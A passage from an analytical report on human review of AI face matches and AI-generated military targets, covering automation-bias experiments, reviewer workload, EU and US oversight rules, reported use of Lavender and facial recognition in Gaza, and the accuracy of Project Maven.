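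Reviewers should have to make their own judgement first and then compare it with the software's answer every time, because letting them choose when to see that answer doesn't achieve the same thing. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people in Germany judged 160 pairs of faces with help from software that was right 92.5% of the time. They saw its answer immediately for half the pairs and only on request for the other half, where they asked for it about 27% of the time. Overall accuracy was the same either way, because people tended to follow the answer when they asked for it and missed many correct answers when they didn't.

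Hiding the software's answer is difficult when reviewers check flags, because they know that the software matched every pair they receive. A unit can hide the answer by mixing in pairs that the software rejected. One such pair for every four flags would add a quarter to the workload. The unit should also lock the reviewer's first answer and send disagreements with the software to somebody else. Participants in the time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues also gave a first answer, but often abandoned it when they saw the software's.

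Researchers disagree about whether to show reviewers the similarity score. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) gave 149 people three candidates with "confidence" scores of 98, 90 and 84, assigned at random. The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants, who rated the candidate with 98 as most like the person in the search photograph (4.21 on average, against 3.58 and 3.20). Altogether, 110 participants picked one of the three as the perpetrator, and the researchers counted all of those choices as misidentifications.

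Mueller and colleagues nevertheless recommend always showing the score, because the word "match" alone pushed people further towards accepting. A review can account for both findings by hiding the word and the score until the reviewer has answered, then showing the score with the threshold beside it. Showing the score may not help much, though. Kokje and colleagues report that scores did not reduce reliance on wrong advice in any of three earlier studies, although in one of them, Mueller's, the software gave no wrong advice.

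*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) suggests sending human reviewers only the cases in which the software is uncertain, because more of its errors occur near the match threshold. This could save many hours of review when the software controls entry to an office. It would be dangerous before a detention or an attack, because a wanted man's brother may score far above the threshold and nobody would check the match. A safer use of the finding is to give every flag the normal review time and flags near the threshold more.

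### Design choices that are only plausible

A second reviewer helps if he catches errors that the first one missed. In the checkpoint example, the invented reviewer, who rejects 60% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones, cuts the worse system's 499 wrong flags to about 200. If a second reviewer does equally well on the remaining flags, and the guards act only when both confirm, about 80 innocent people stay flagged. The two reviews together also reduce the number of listed people flagged from 90 to about 81. But both reviewers look at the same photographs, so they may make the same mistakes. If the second catches only a quarter of the errors that the first missed, about 150 innocent people stay flagged.

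A second reviewer should at least not see the first reviewer's answer, since Howard and colleagues found that a label from another person influences people as much as one from a computer. Giving the two reviewers different jobs may be more useful. One could compare the faces while the other checks, without seeing the score, whether the rest of the file fits the man.

Planting flags known to be wrong among the real ones would show whether reviewers are paying attention. It might also keep them alert, because people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on military face reviews.

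The planted flags have to resemble real mistakes. A good source is volunteers who are not on the watchlist but whom the software flagged during testing. The unit also needs a reliable way to withdraw each planted flag before guards or pilots can act on it.

A few planted flags give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer rejects them. If a reviewer rejects 12 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. A unit should therefore pool the results over weeks before it praises or removes anyone.

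Commanders can also use planted flags to set how many cases a reviewer handles in a shift. Experiments on fatigue and time pressure justify some limit, but they don't establish whether it should be 30 or 60. If reviewers reject 60% of planted flags in their second hour and 40% in their sixth, the limit is too high.

Protecting reviewers who refuse also makes obvious sense, but it has no measured effect on how many wrong flags they catch.

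*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check whether oversight meets the rules, from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether it works. Establishing that a reviewer would reject a wrong match requires a trial, for example one that plants wrong matches among the system's flags, because a checklist can establish only that he had training and a "reject" button.

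### The time budget

In the checkpoint example, the better system produces 140 flags and the worse one 589. Suppose all of a system's flags arrive on one day, properly reviewing each one takes ten minutes, and each reviewer can spend six hours of a shift comparing faces.

| | Better system | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 140 | 589 |
| Review time | about 23 hours | about 98 hours |
| Reviewers needed | 4 | 17 |
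| Reviewers needed if two people check each flag | 8 | 33 |

A force with four reviewers and the worse system would have less than two and a half minutes for each flag, but it could still record that a human had reviewed all 589.

The force should therefore set the threshold and the number of reviewers at the same meeting. Suppose the four hurried reviewers reject only 40% of wrong flags instead of 60%. They leave about 300 innocent people flagged, along with 86 people on the force's list. If the force raises the threshold until the system produces 80 right flags and 50 wrong ones, the same four reviewers can spend ten minutes on each flag, and they leave about 20 innocent people and 76 people on the list flagged. With the low threshold, the force would catch about ten more people on its list and wrongly act against about 280 more who aren't on it.

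An engineer who lowers the threshold to catch more suspects may not realize that the extra flags leave reviewers less time for each one. It is easier to start with the reviewers' available time and calculate how many flags they can handle. Four reviewers working six hours each have 1,440 minutes. At ten minutes per flag, that is enough for 144 flags, or 72 if two people check each one. Whoever is responsible for the threshold should treat that number as the daily limit. If more flags come in, the extra ones should lapse without action unless someone brings in more reviewers.

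Daily totals also hide queues. Four reviewers can handle 24 flags an hour. If 40 arrive in the hour when workers enter a base, the last man waits about 40 minutes, and the guards with him will be tempted to decide for themselves.

### The European rule that two people must confirm

The European Union's AI Act contains the most specific legal requirement for human review of face matches. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a database. Nobody may act on an identification from these systems unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

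These provisions match several items on the checklist, but they don't specify how long a check must take or require evidence from outside the system. Without such evidence, two competent people could separately compare the same two photographs and make the same mistake.

The Act's explanatory recital makes the rule even less demanding. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and an automatic log entry for each confirmation could be enough. One of the two reviewers may also be the person operating the system, who is poorly placed to make a separate check if they have already seen the system report a match.

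The two-person rule has a wide exception, which covers the civilian uses closest to a military checkpoint. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

The rule does not apply to anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the regulation was published on 24 July, and National Law Review reports that it took effect three days later, before the original deadline.

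Article 2(3) of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems to the extent that they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the reason that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military uses. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, the Act would probably apply to searches by civilian border guards who share cameras with an army, although a national law could then exempt the guards from the two-person check. A commander could still adopt the check voluntarily, and could improve it by requiring one of the two confirmations to come from another source.

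### The American ban and its waiver

In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control and immigration enforcement, issued Directive 139-08. It forbids staff to use AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement action, civil enforcement or the denial of government benefits, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. This comes closer to requiring an independent source than the European rule, which specifies how many people must check. But, as with other bans on sole reliance, an officer can comply by adding a weak second reason, such as that the man looked nervous.

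Practice may be looser than the rule. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT Nov2025* (2025) complains that ICE agents apparently have discretion to treat a face match as settling a person's immigration status even when other evidence contradicts it. If so, agents can disregard the evidence that could expose a false match. An older DHS directive, issued in 2023 specifically for facial recognition, also barred relying on it alone for civil enforcement. That directive disappeared from the department's website in February 2025, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*.

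A revised version of Directive 139-08 took effect in September 2026. It keeps the ban, which now explicitly covers arrests, searches and seizures, but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. According to MeriTalk, the officer must consult relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the reasons, and cannot waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy. Critics quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* object that a waiver does not require review by the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an end date.

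Some power to grant exceptions is defensible, because the people who write a ban can't foresee every emergency. But an exception with no end date can stay in force after the emergency ends, and a wrongly arrested person has no way to learn that the ban didn't apply to him. A military unit that copies the ban should make each exception expire within days and record in the file which officer granted it.

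The revision also narrowed the human oversight requirement to "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. According to FedScoop's November article, Homeland Security Investigations has classified some planned uses as not high-impact, partly because staff will review the output before acting. A promise of human review can thus exempt a system from the directive's human oversight requirement. An auditor should ask to see the review itself before accepting that classification.

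### Is it too slow for combat?

People can do much of the checking before the moment of decision, which partly addresses the objection that a soldier under fire can't spend ten minutes on each flag. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about how much can be done in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast two positions. Roorda's is that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before launching it. The other, which they attribute to Peter Asaro among others, is that a human must decide on each individual attack close to the time it happens.

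They agree with Roorda that control doesn't have to be close in time or place. An airline pilot leaves split-second manoeuvres to the collision-avoidance system, but can still be responsible for a crash if he failed to check beforehand that the system would let him do his duty. But they doubt that a procedure on paper is enough. Before a launch, a general would have to judge, among many other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether his staff could switch it off at once. Few commanders may understand the technology well enough to do that.

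Planned attacks allow hours or days for review, so time pressure doesn't justify skipping any of the checklist. Before takeoff, the unit can compare the photographs, test the reason for the listing and find an independent source. Some questions have to wait until just before the strike, such as whether the man in view is the man in the file, whether he is surrendering and who is standing next to him. The reviewer who answers them needs a live picture and a working way to stop the attack.

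With **fleeting targets**, a drone may have a wanted man in sight for only four minutes. If seven of the ten minutes of review concern his file, reviewers can do that part the week before, which leaves three minutes of work on the face and the scene. The unit can also agree in advance which independent signs would count, such as a known vehicle together with an intercepted call from the same street. If the sign doesn't appear in time, the default of not firing applies and the man drives away, and sometimes he will attack again before the force finds him. If nobody had reviewed a man's file before he came into view, four minutes is too short for a proper review, so the unit should follow him if it can and not fire.

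People acting in self-defence have only seconds to decide, but the identity of someone who is already shooting hardly matters. Crews of guns that shoot down missiles can check beforehand which aircraft use the area, when to switch on the automatic mode and how to switch it off. At a checkpoint, the most useful preparation is to make clear to guards what a match means. The unit can state in its orders that a match is never a sign of an attack, and the guard's screen can display "keep him here and call" instead of "match". If a guard shoots a man who was reaching for his papers, investigators should examine what the unit had told its guards about matches as well as the seconds before the shot.

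## Judging the review of AI-generated targets and face matches in Gaza

The war in Gaza began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli forces reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to pick people to bomb, and facial recognition to pick people to detain. The checklist for reviewing a single flag applies to both uses, but the evidence is uneven. The officers who described the reviews spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said. It has published its procedures but has not let outsiders examine its systems.

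### How Lavender reportedly chose names

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call released that April. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

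Developers fed the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned their characteristics and searched for them in everyone else. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave examples of such characteristics in a 2021 book about a similar "target machine": being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. In wartime Gaza, people also changed phones and moved often because they were fleeing.

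Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI about a tool that the organisation believes was Lavender or a closely related system. The tool used "positive unlabelled learning", in which developers label some known members of the targeted group and leave everyone else unlabelled. The unlabelled people therefore include both civilians and undiscovered members, which makes it hard to tell whether the tool has flagged a civilian or correctly identified a member.

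The label "Hamas operative" also came to cover more people. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained on such data can classify a rescue worker as a militant because of his pattern of calls. B., a senior officer, said that the definition was at times broadened to include police officers and civil defence staff, and that on days with too few targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". A reviewer who checked only whether a man fitted the label would have approved all of these targets.

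### What 10% of 37,000 means

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. called this the peak and said that the number changed constantly with the threshold for marking someone. The figure is the number of people flagged, not the number attacked or killed.

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's report, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They found that 90% of the names were accurate, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the system wrongly flagged 3,700 people.

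That figure is less certain than it looks. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14% through sampling error alone, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. The sample may also have come from a higher threshold than the one officers used on days when they ran short of targets. Each time they lowered the threshold, the share of errors probably rose.

It's also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. The test reportedly measured "affiliation with Hamas", while B. took the other 10% to be people outside its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without fighting. If the checkers counted such people as correct, more than 10% of those flagged were civilians. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) rightly points out that nobody independent audited the figure.

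If the 10% figure is accurate, the software would have wrongly flagged only about one in 600 of the residents it should have left alone, so the figure doesn't mean that the software was crude. The number wrongly flagged is large because the system scored almost everybody.

### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

The officers said that the only human check required for suspected junior militants was whether the target was male, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. B. judged this from the person's voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each name, did "dozens of them every day", and told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

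The 20-second figure comes only from B. He was describing the check of the target's sex, and an examination of expected civilian deaths still followed. Other reviewers may have taken longer, but one officer said that checking the information was worth an officer's time only when the target was a senior commander.

The sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. E., another officer, said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. But the army reportedly approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, and one source said that a few weeks later officers began tracking everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, B.'s check may have preceded attacks on only a small share of the 37,000 people.

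Spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,170 hours, which 25 analysts reviewing for six hours a day could finish in about six weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong and the analysts caught only three in ten of those, they would remove about 1,110 people from the list, with less than six hours' work for each person removed.

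Ten minutes may well be too short to judge whether someone belongs to an armed group. In earlier wars, officers cross-checked evidence at length before they approved the killing of a single person. At two hours a name, reviewing the list in the same six weeks would take about 300 analysts. If the army couldn't spare that many at the start of a war, as it might reasonably argue, it could have put fewer names on the list.

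Lack of time may not always have limited B.'s review. Fifty names at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes, so unless other duties filled his day, he could have checked much more than a voice.

The check was also poorly suited to catching the errors. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. Listening to the voice on that phone would expose the mistake only if a woman had it. If half of the 3,700 were women, the check would remove 1,850 people and leave 1,850 men, and the sources said no mechanism existed to find those men.

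B. nonetheless defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that a grieving soldier would choose targets badly, and that is a reason to let software propose names. It doesn't justify dropping the human check, because a reviewer who can only remove names from a list can't add anyone to it out of revenge.

### From a name to a house

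Officers entered names into a tool called Where's Daddy, which located people by tracking their phones and alerted the officers when a person came home, where his family usually was too. One officer said he once added about 1,200 names "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He could affect more lives this way than by approving or rejecting any single target.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military was using a tool with this function, but could not document when or where. It also warned that a phone's location can't establish that a particular person is there. An officer quoted in a longer reprint of Abraham's report said his unit understood that a target was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after the man had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. Another check just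 before the strike might have shown that the man had gone.

The later check on civilian deaths was reportedly automated too. Software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as five people, even if displaced relatives had moved in. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. It included population figures for each of 620 blocks in Gaza, and these were consistent with a ten-year-old census. This fits the officers' description, although Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data.

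The officers said the army also stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets. It therefore had no routine way to find out whether the 90% figure still held.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects as targets, rather than people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that it produced 100 targets in one day in May 2021, whereas the military had previously produced 50 a year. B.'s account of spending 20 seconds on each target is about Lavender, so it isn't evidence of how people reviewed the Gospel's suggestions. But the Gospel's targets reportedly include the family homes of suspected militants, and a home is the wrong target if the man was wrongly suspected.

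### Israel's account

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. The IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack.

The IDF (2024) gives a fuller account in an article last updated on 19 October 2026. A binding procedure requires a trained analyst to identify every target, and the analyst may not rely solely on Lavender or the Gospel. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding. Specialists from different professions then assess the proposed target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing operational, policy, humanitarian and legal considerations. The procedures also require feasible precautions and an individual assessment of military advantage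 and expected civilian harm for each strike. The IDF says that the tools make the analysis more precise and reduce errors. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, it added that the tools had "minimised collateral damage".

The article doesn't specify whether a legal adviser examines each target. A., who served in a target operation room, told Abraham that the army's international law department had given "sweeping approval" for high civilian casualties. On his account, lawyers approved a policy, but an investigator can't tell from that whether any of them looked at a particular name.

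| The reviewer needs | What the officers described for junior targets | What the IDF describes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence he can inspect | No duty to look at the raw intelligence | Analysts have access to the relevant sources |
| An independent source | A voice check only | An independent examination; Lavender is never the sole basis |
| Enough time | 20 seconds, according to one officer | No figure |
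| Training | They knew of the 10% error rate | Analysts train on the binding procedure |
| Authority to refuse | They had to treat a flag as an order, and superiors shouted for more targets | An officer and a commander must each approve |
| A default of no action | A marked man became a target when he came home | No strike without a commander's decision |

If the officers are right, the review failed on almost every item, and the officers' knowledge of the error rate made things worse because they could not act on it. If the IDF's description is accurate, the review passes on independence and the default, but it is not known how much time reviewers had or how refusals were treated.

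The IDF's and the officers' accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. An analyst who confirmed that a voice was male could claim to have obeyed the ban on relying solely on AI, since the voice is formally a second piece of evidence.

One IDF denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which a Unit 8200 commander described a system that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The IDF may mean that Lavender is a different system, but the commander said the military had used software of this kind in 2021.

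The testimony that reviewers barely examined many junior targets seems credible because several officers described the same check, and some of them defended it. How many of the 37,000 names reviewers handled this way is unknown.

### Face matches at checkpoints and from drones

In March 2024, the New York Times revealed Israel's facial recognition programme in Gaza. Its article, Frenkel's *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, relied on intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers, who also spoke anonymously. Three of them said they came forward because they considered the programme a misuse of time and resources.

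Unit 8200 first used the technology to look for Israeli hostages and later to find people with ties to Hamas. Soldiers carried cameras equipped with it and set up others at checkpoints on the roads Palestinians were using to flee. The software came from Corsight, an Israeli company whose president has said that the software works with extreme angles, darkness and poor pictures, even from drones. An officer told Frenkel that it performed poorly when footage was grainy or faces were obscured, and that it wrongly linked some people to Hamas.

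Officers therefore added Google Photos, a free consumer service. They uploaded pictures of known people and searched for the same faces elsewhere. One officer found it better than other technology at matching partly hidden faces. But the public version of Google Photos doesn't show a similarity score or let users set a match threshold, so a reviewer can judge the strength of a match only by looking. Google told the newspaper that the service "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs".

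Together, the two tools could reportedly pick out faces in crowds and grainy drone footage. Frenkel describes soldiers detaining people after a match, but no air strike based on a match. Andersin, writing for the Lieber Institute, treats a link between face matches and Lavender as possible. Neither gives the false-positive rate or watchlist size needed to apply the checkpoint arithmetic here.

Other evidence confirms that the scans took place. Andersin cites a November 2023 UN report that displaced people had to show identity documents and undergo what appeared to be a face scan. The research group Forensic Architecture identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled cameras.

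### The detention of Mosab Abu Toha

On 19 November 2023 the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha, on his way to Egypt with his family, reached a checkpoint on Gaza's central highway carrying his three-year-old son. Soldiers told him to step out of the crowd, handcuffed him and sat him under a tent with several dozen other men. He said he had shown no identification, but within half an hour soldiers called him by his full legal name. They blindfolded him and took him to a detention centre, where, he said, interrogators beat and questioned him for two days.

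Three intelligence officials told Frenkel that cameras had scanned his face and that an AI program had found him on a list of wanted people. Someone in his home town, Beit Lahia, had named him as a Hamas operative, but the officials said his file contained no specific intelligence to explain the accusation.

The military said at the time that it had questioned Abu Toha because of intelligence about interactions between several civilians and terror organisations. He denies any connection with Hamas. He said soldiers called his interrogation a "mistake" when they released him, and he credits his release to a campaign by journalists. The Intercept (2024) reports that he was never charged.

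The face match was probably correct, because the soldiers had the right name. The problem was his entry on the list. His case would count as a success in a test of the software, and an expert comparing the photographs would have confirmed the match. Reviewers could find the error only at the second point of review, when they ask why a person is on the list and whether that justifies holding him.

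No public account describes such a review before his interrogation. An army spokesman declined to discuss the system with the New York Times, so an unreported review may have taken place during that half hour. If so, the reviewer had enough time to read a file with nothing specific in it, and either accepted a bare accusation as sufficient or had no authority to let him go.

The policy behind the list made cases like this likely. One official said the guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad. Interrogators asked Palestinian prisoners to name people they believed belonged to Hamas, and soldiers then searched for those people, hoping to get more intelligence. A prisoner under interrogation has reasons to name someone whether or not that person belongs to Hamas. If the aim was only to question people, doubt about an entry was no reason to remove it, and the reviewer had little to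 decide.

### What the reporting of 2025 and 2026 added

A yearbook article from the European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) still traced public knowledge of the Gospel and Lavender to the investigations of 2023 and 2024. *NAZA*, a documentary produced by the Guardian and named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, added more testimony in September 2026. Its directors, Abraham and Rachel Szor, interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel.

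The film offers some support for the account of Where's Daddy. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), an NPR review, describes testimony that the military listened to what children said to learn whether their fathers were at home. This is better evidence of a father's presence than the position of his phone, but a reviewer who has it also knows that a child is in the house. In *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), another soldier recalls a strike on a flat after the father had gone out and left his phone behind. The soldier said both of the man's daughters died.

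The film is weaker as confirmation of Lavender's review process, partly because it is not independent of Abraham, who also wrote the original report. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* notes that the witnesses cover different subjects, with one describing an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives. The 24 witnesses therefore do not all confirm a 20-second check. The newspaper also objects that the film-makers did not ask the IDF for a response before publication.

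According to the IDF, many intelligence staff were involved only while a strike was being planned, so they may have mistaken an early estimate for what the commander finally approved. The objection is serious because B. might not have known what happened to a name after he approved it. The film-makers reply that some of their witnesses took part in final authorisations and that they compared testimony with classified documents. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* raises the right follow-up question, which is whether those particular witnesses supplied the claims about final decisions.

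What the 2024 sources said about civilian deaths has stronger support. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* summarises a separate investigation that drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on low-ranking fighters even at the risk of killing up to 20 civilians. The IDF acknowledges numerical thresholds but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be. The order concerns who could approve an attack, so it isn't evidence of how carefully anyone had identified the target.

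Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that a human signature reveals very little when an army approves targets by the thousand. He cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. That is about 430 a day, and 12 reviewers could spend ten minutes on each, so the volume alone doesn't prove his point. His argument about scale is more persuasive, because officers can defend each strike separately while nobody answers for the total number of people killed by mistake.

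New witnesses may be harder to find. The Irish Times' *‘You hack her phone, then you kill her’* (2026) reported in October that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had ordered the attorney general and the Shin Bet security service to identify and prosecute the film's interviewees.

### Records that would decide between the accounts

More anonymous testimony is unlikely to settle the dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. A few kinds of record would be enough:

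- **Review logs.** If the IDF is right, they will show analysts opening source documents before they approved junior targets, and refusing a noticeable share of them. If B.'s experience was typical, they will show approvals within seconds and hardly any refusals except for women.
- **The accuracy test.** The file on the several hundred sampled names should give the threshold, the definition of a correct answer and the evidence the checkers used.
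- **The orders.** The approval given about two weeks into the war would show whether officers had permission to skip the independent examination that the standing procedure requires.
- **Strike files.** An investigator could draw 200 files on junior targets at random. If every one contained an independent examination of the man's identity and role, the investigator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all such files lacked one.

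Estimates of civilian deaths made before each strike would also help, but militaries rarely publish them. Emily Tripp, director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Arab News in *Can an Israeli film change the debate* that these estimates would show what a military knew about civilians before it struck.

For the checkpoints, an investigator would need the similarity scores, the reason each person was listed, and the names of the people soldiers stopped and later released. In Abu Toha's case, the access log for his file would show whether anyone opened it in the half hour before soldiers called his name.

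## Tracing a mistaken US strike back to the machine and the reviewer

Outsiders can often find out who died in a mistaken US strike, but it is much harder for them to learn whether software picked out the target and what the person who approved it had looked at. The remedy depends on those facts. The force needs a better model or a higher threshold if the software misidentified a farm truck as a rocket launcher, but a better model wouldn't help if the software correctly identified a truck and an officer assumed that fighters were in it.

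### What an inquiry needs on file

| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| The image or data the system used | Whether the system made a mistake at all |
| The model version | Whether the fault is peculiar to that version, and which other strikes it may have affected |
| The score and the threshold | Whether the flag was strong or barely passed, and whether someone had lowered the bar |
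| A copy of the reviewer's screen | Whether he could have seen the error |
| The time he spent | Whether he had a chance to examine the flag |
| His reasons for approving | What he believed the target was, and so which belief was false |
| The other sources he consulted | Whether anything independent supported the flag or contradicted it |

A partial set of records can mislead an investigator. Suppose the log contains a score of 0.55, just over the threshold of 0.5, but nobody saved a copy of what the reviewer saw. The investigator might blame the reviewer for ignoring a weak score when his screen had shown only a red box around the truck.

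The records also have to be linked. Each flag needs a number that people copy into the target file and then into the strike report. Otherwise, a force can hold millions of detections and thousands of strike reports and still be unable to match them. Reviewers should write down their reasons before the strike, because they will remember their doubts differently once they know who died.

### From a dot on a map to an approved target

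An inquiry has to distinguish between two things called Maven. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, produced computer-vision models that find objects in imagery. Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir, lets staff view those detections alongside other intelligence and plan attacks. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) traces both through the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the source of much of what outsiders know about them.

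A moving target usually starts as a detection, when models search drone video, satellite pictures or radar data and mark each object they recognise. The platform then puts the detection on a map. Manson described the result to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", with white dots that show each object's elevation, its coordinates and whether it is friend or foe (Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*). A person accepts or rejects the detection. One officer's account to Manson was "Accept. Accept. Accept.", as he agreed with the algorithm in quick succession.

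An accepted detection is still only a proposal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the later steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and the crews who launch the weapon. A known building can enter the platform from an intelligence database without a model first detecting it in a picture.

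An inquiry into a mistaken Ukrainian strike would need records from two armies, because the US Army helped find targets and Ukrainian forces handled the remaining steps. From 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to prepare "points of interest", each with an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location, and passed them to Ukrainian forces. On its busiest day it sent 267, about one every five minutes around the clock.

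Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs the Maven models, said in 2025 that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). He also said a 20-person team had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

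Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that one person had done the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks during the Iran war. If that person worked 12 hours every day, that is about five minutes per target. These figures are a reason to ask for the logs, but they don't measure how long anyone reviewed a real target, and other people may have spent hours on the same files later.

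### How often Maven's detections were right

Maven's team sent its first models to special forces in Somalia at the end of 2017, but the operators found them useless and disconnected them. Later the models sometimes helped, but more than half of their detections were wrong, as Kraus reports. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites lower figures from Manson's book, which puts the first generation's accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

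In the best-known comparison with humans, which Manson reported for Bloomberg News in February 2024, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Airwars wrote in March 2026 that accuracy can also drop below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq. Nobody appears to have published a newer comparison, so the accuracy of the models in use during the Iran war is unknown.

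Using soldiers and Maven together could still be worthwhile at those rates. If their misses were unrelated, only about six tanks in 100 would escape both. But the same snow hides a tank from both, so more would escape.

These figures cover only real tanks. They don't show how often Maven mistakes a tractor for a tank, which is the error that kills civilians. An "accuracy" of 30% could mean that the model finds three in ten tanks, or that three in ten of the objects it flags are tanks. A commander with other ways of finding tanks could accept the first. In the second case, a reviewer who accepts every flag approves seven wrong targets out of ten.

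Maven's clearest advantage is speed. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, describes a test in which Maven took less than a second to detect a man in a video feed whom a person had needed 40 seconds to notice, though the test covered only one video. During a live raid, an algorithm also detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the project had not been delayed. The military could test this claim by running the models of the time on the recorded video. Stored imagery can be used to show whether the software contributed to a mistaken strike, was not at fault, or would have helped prevent one.

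### A correct detection in Barisha

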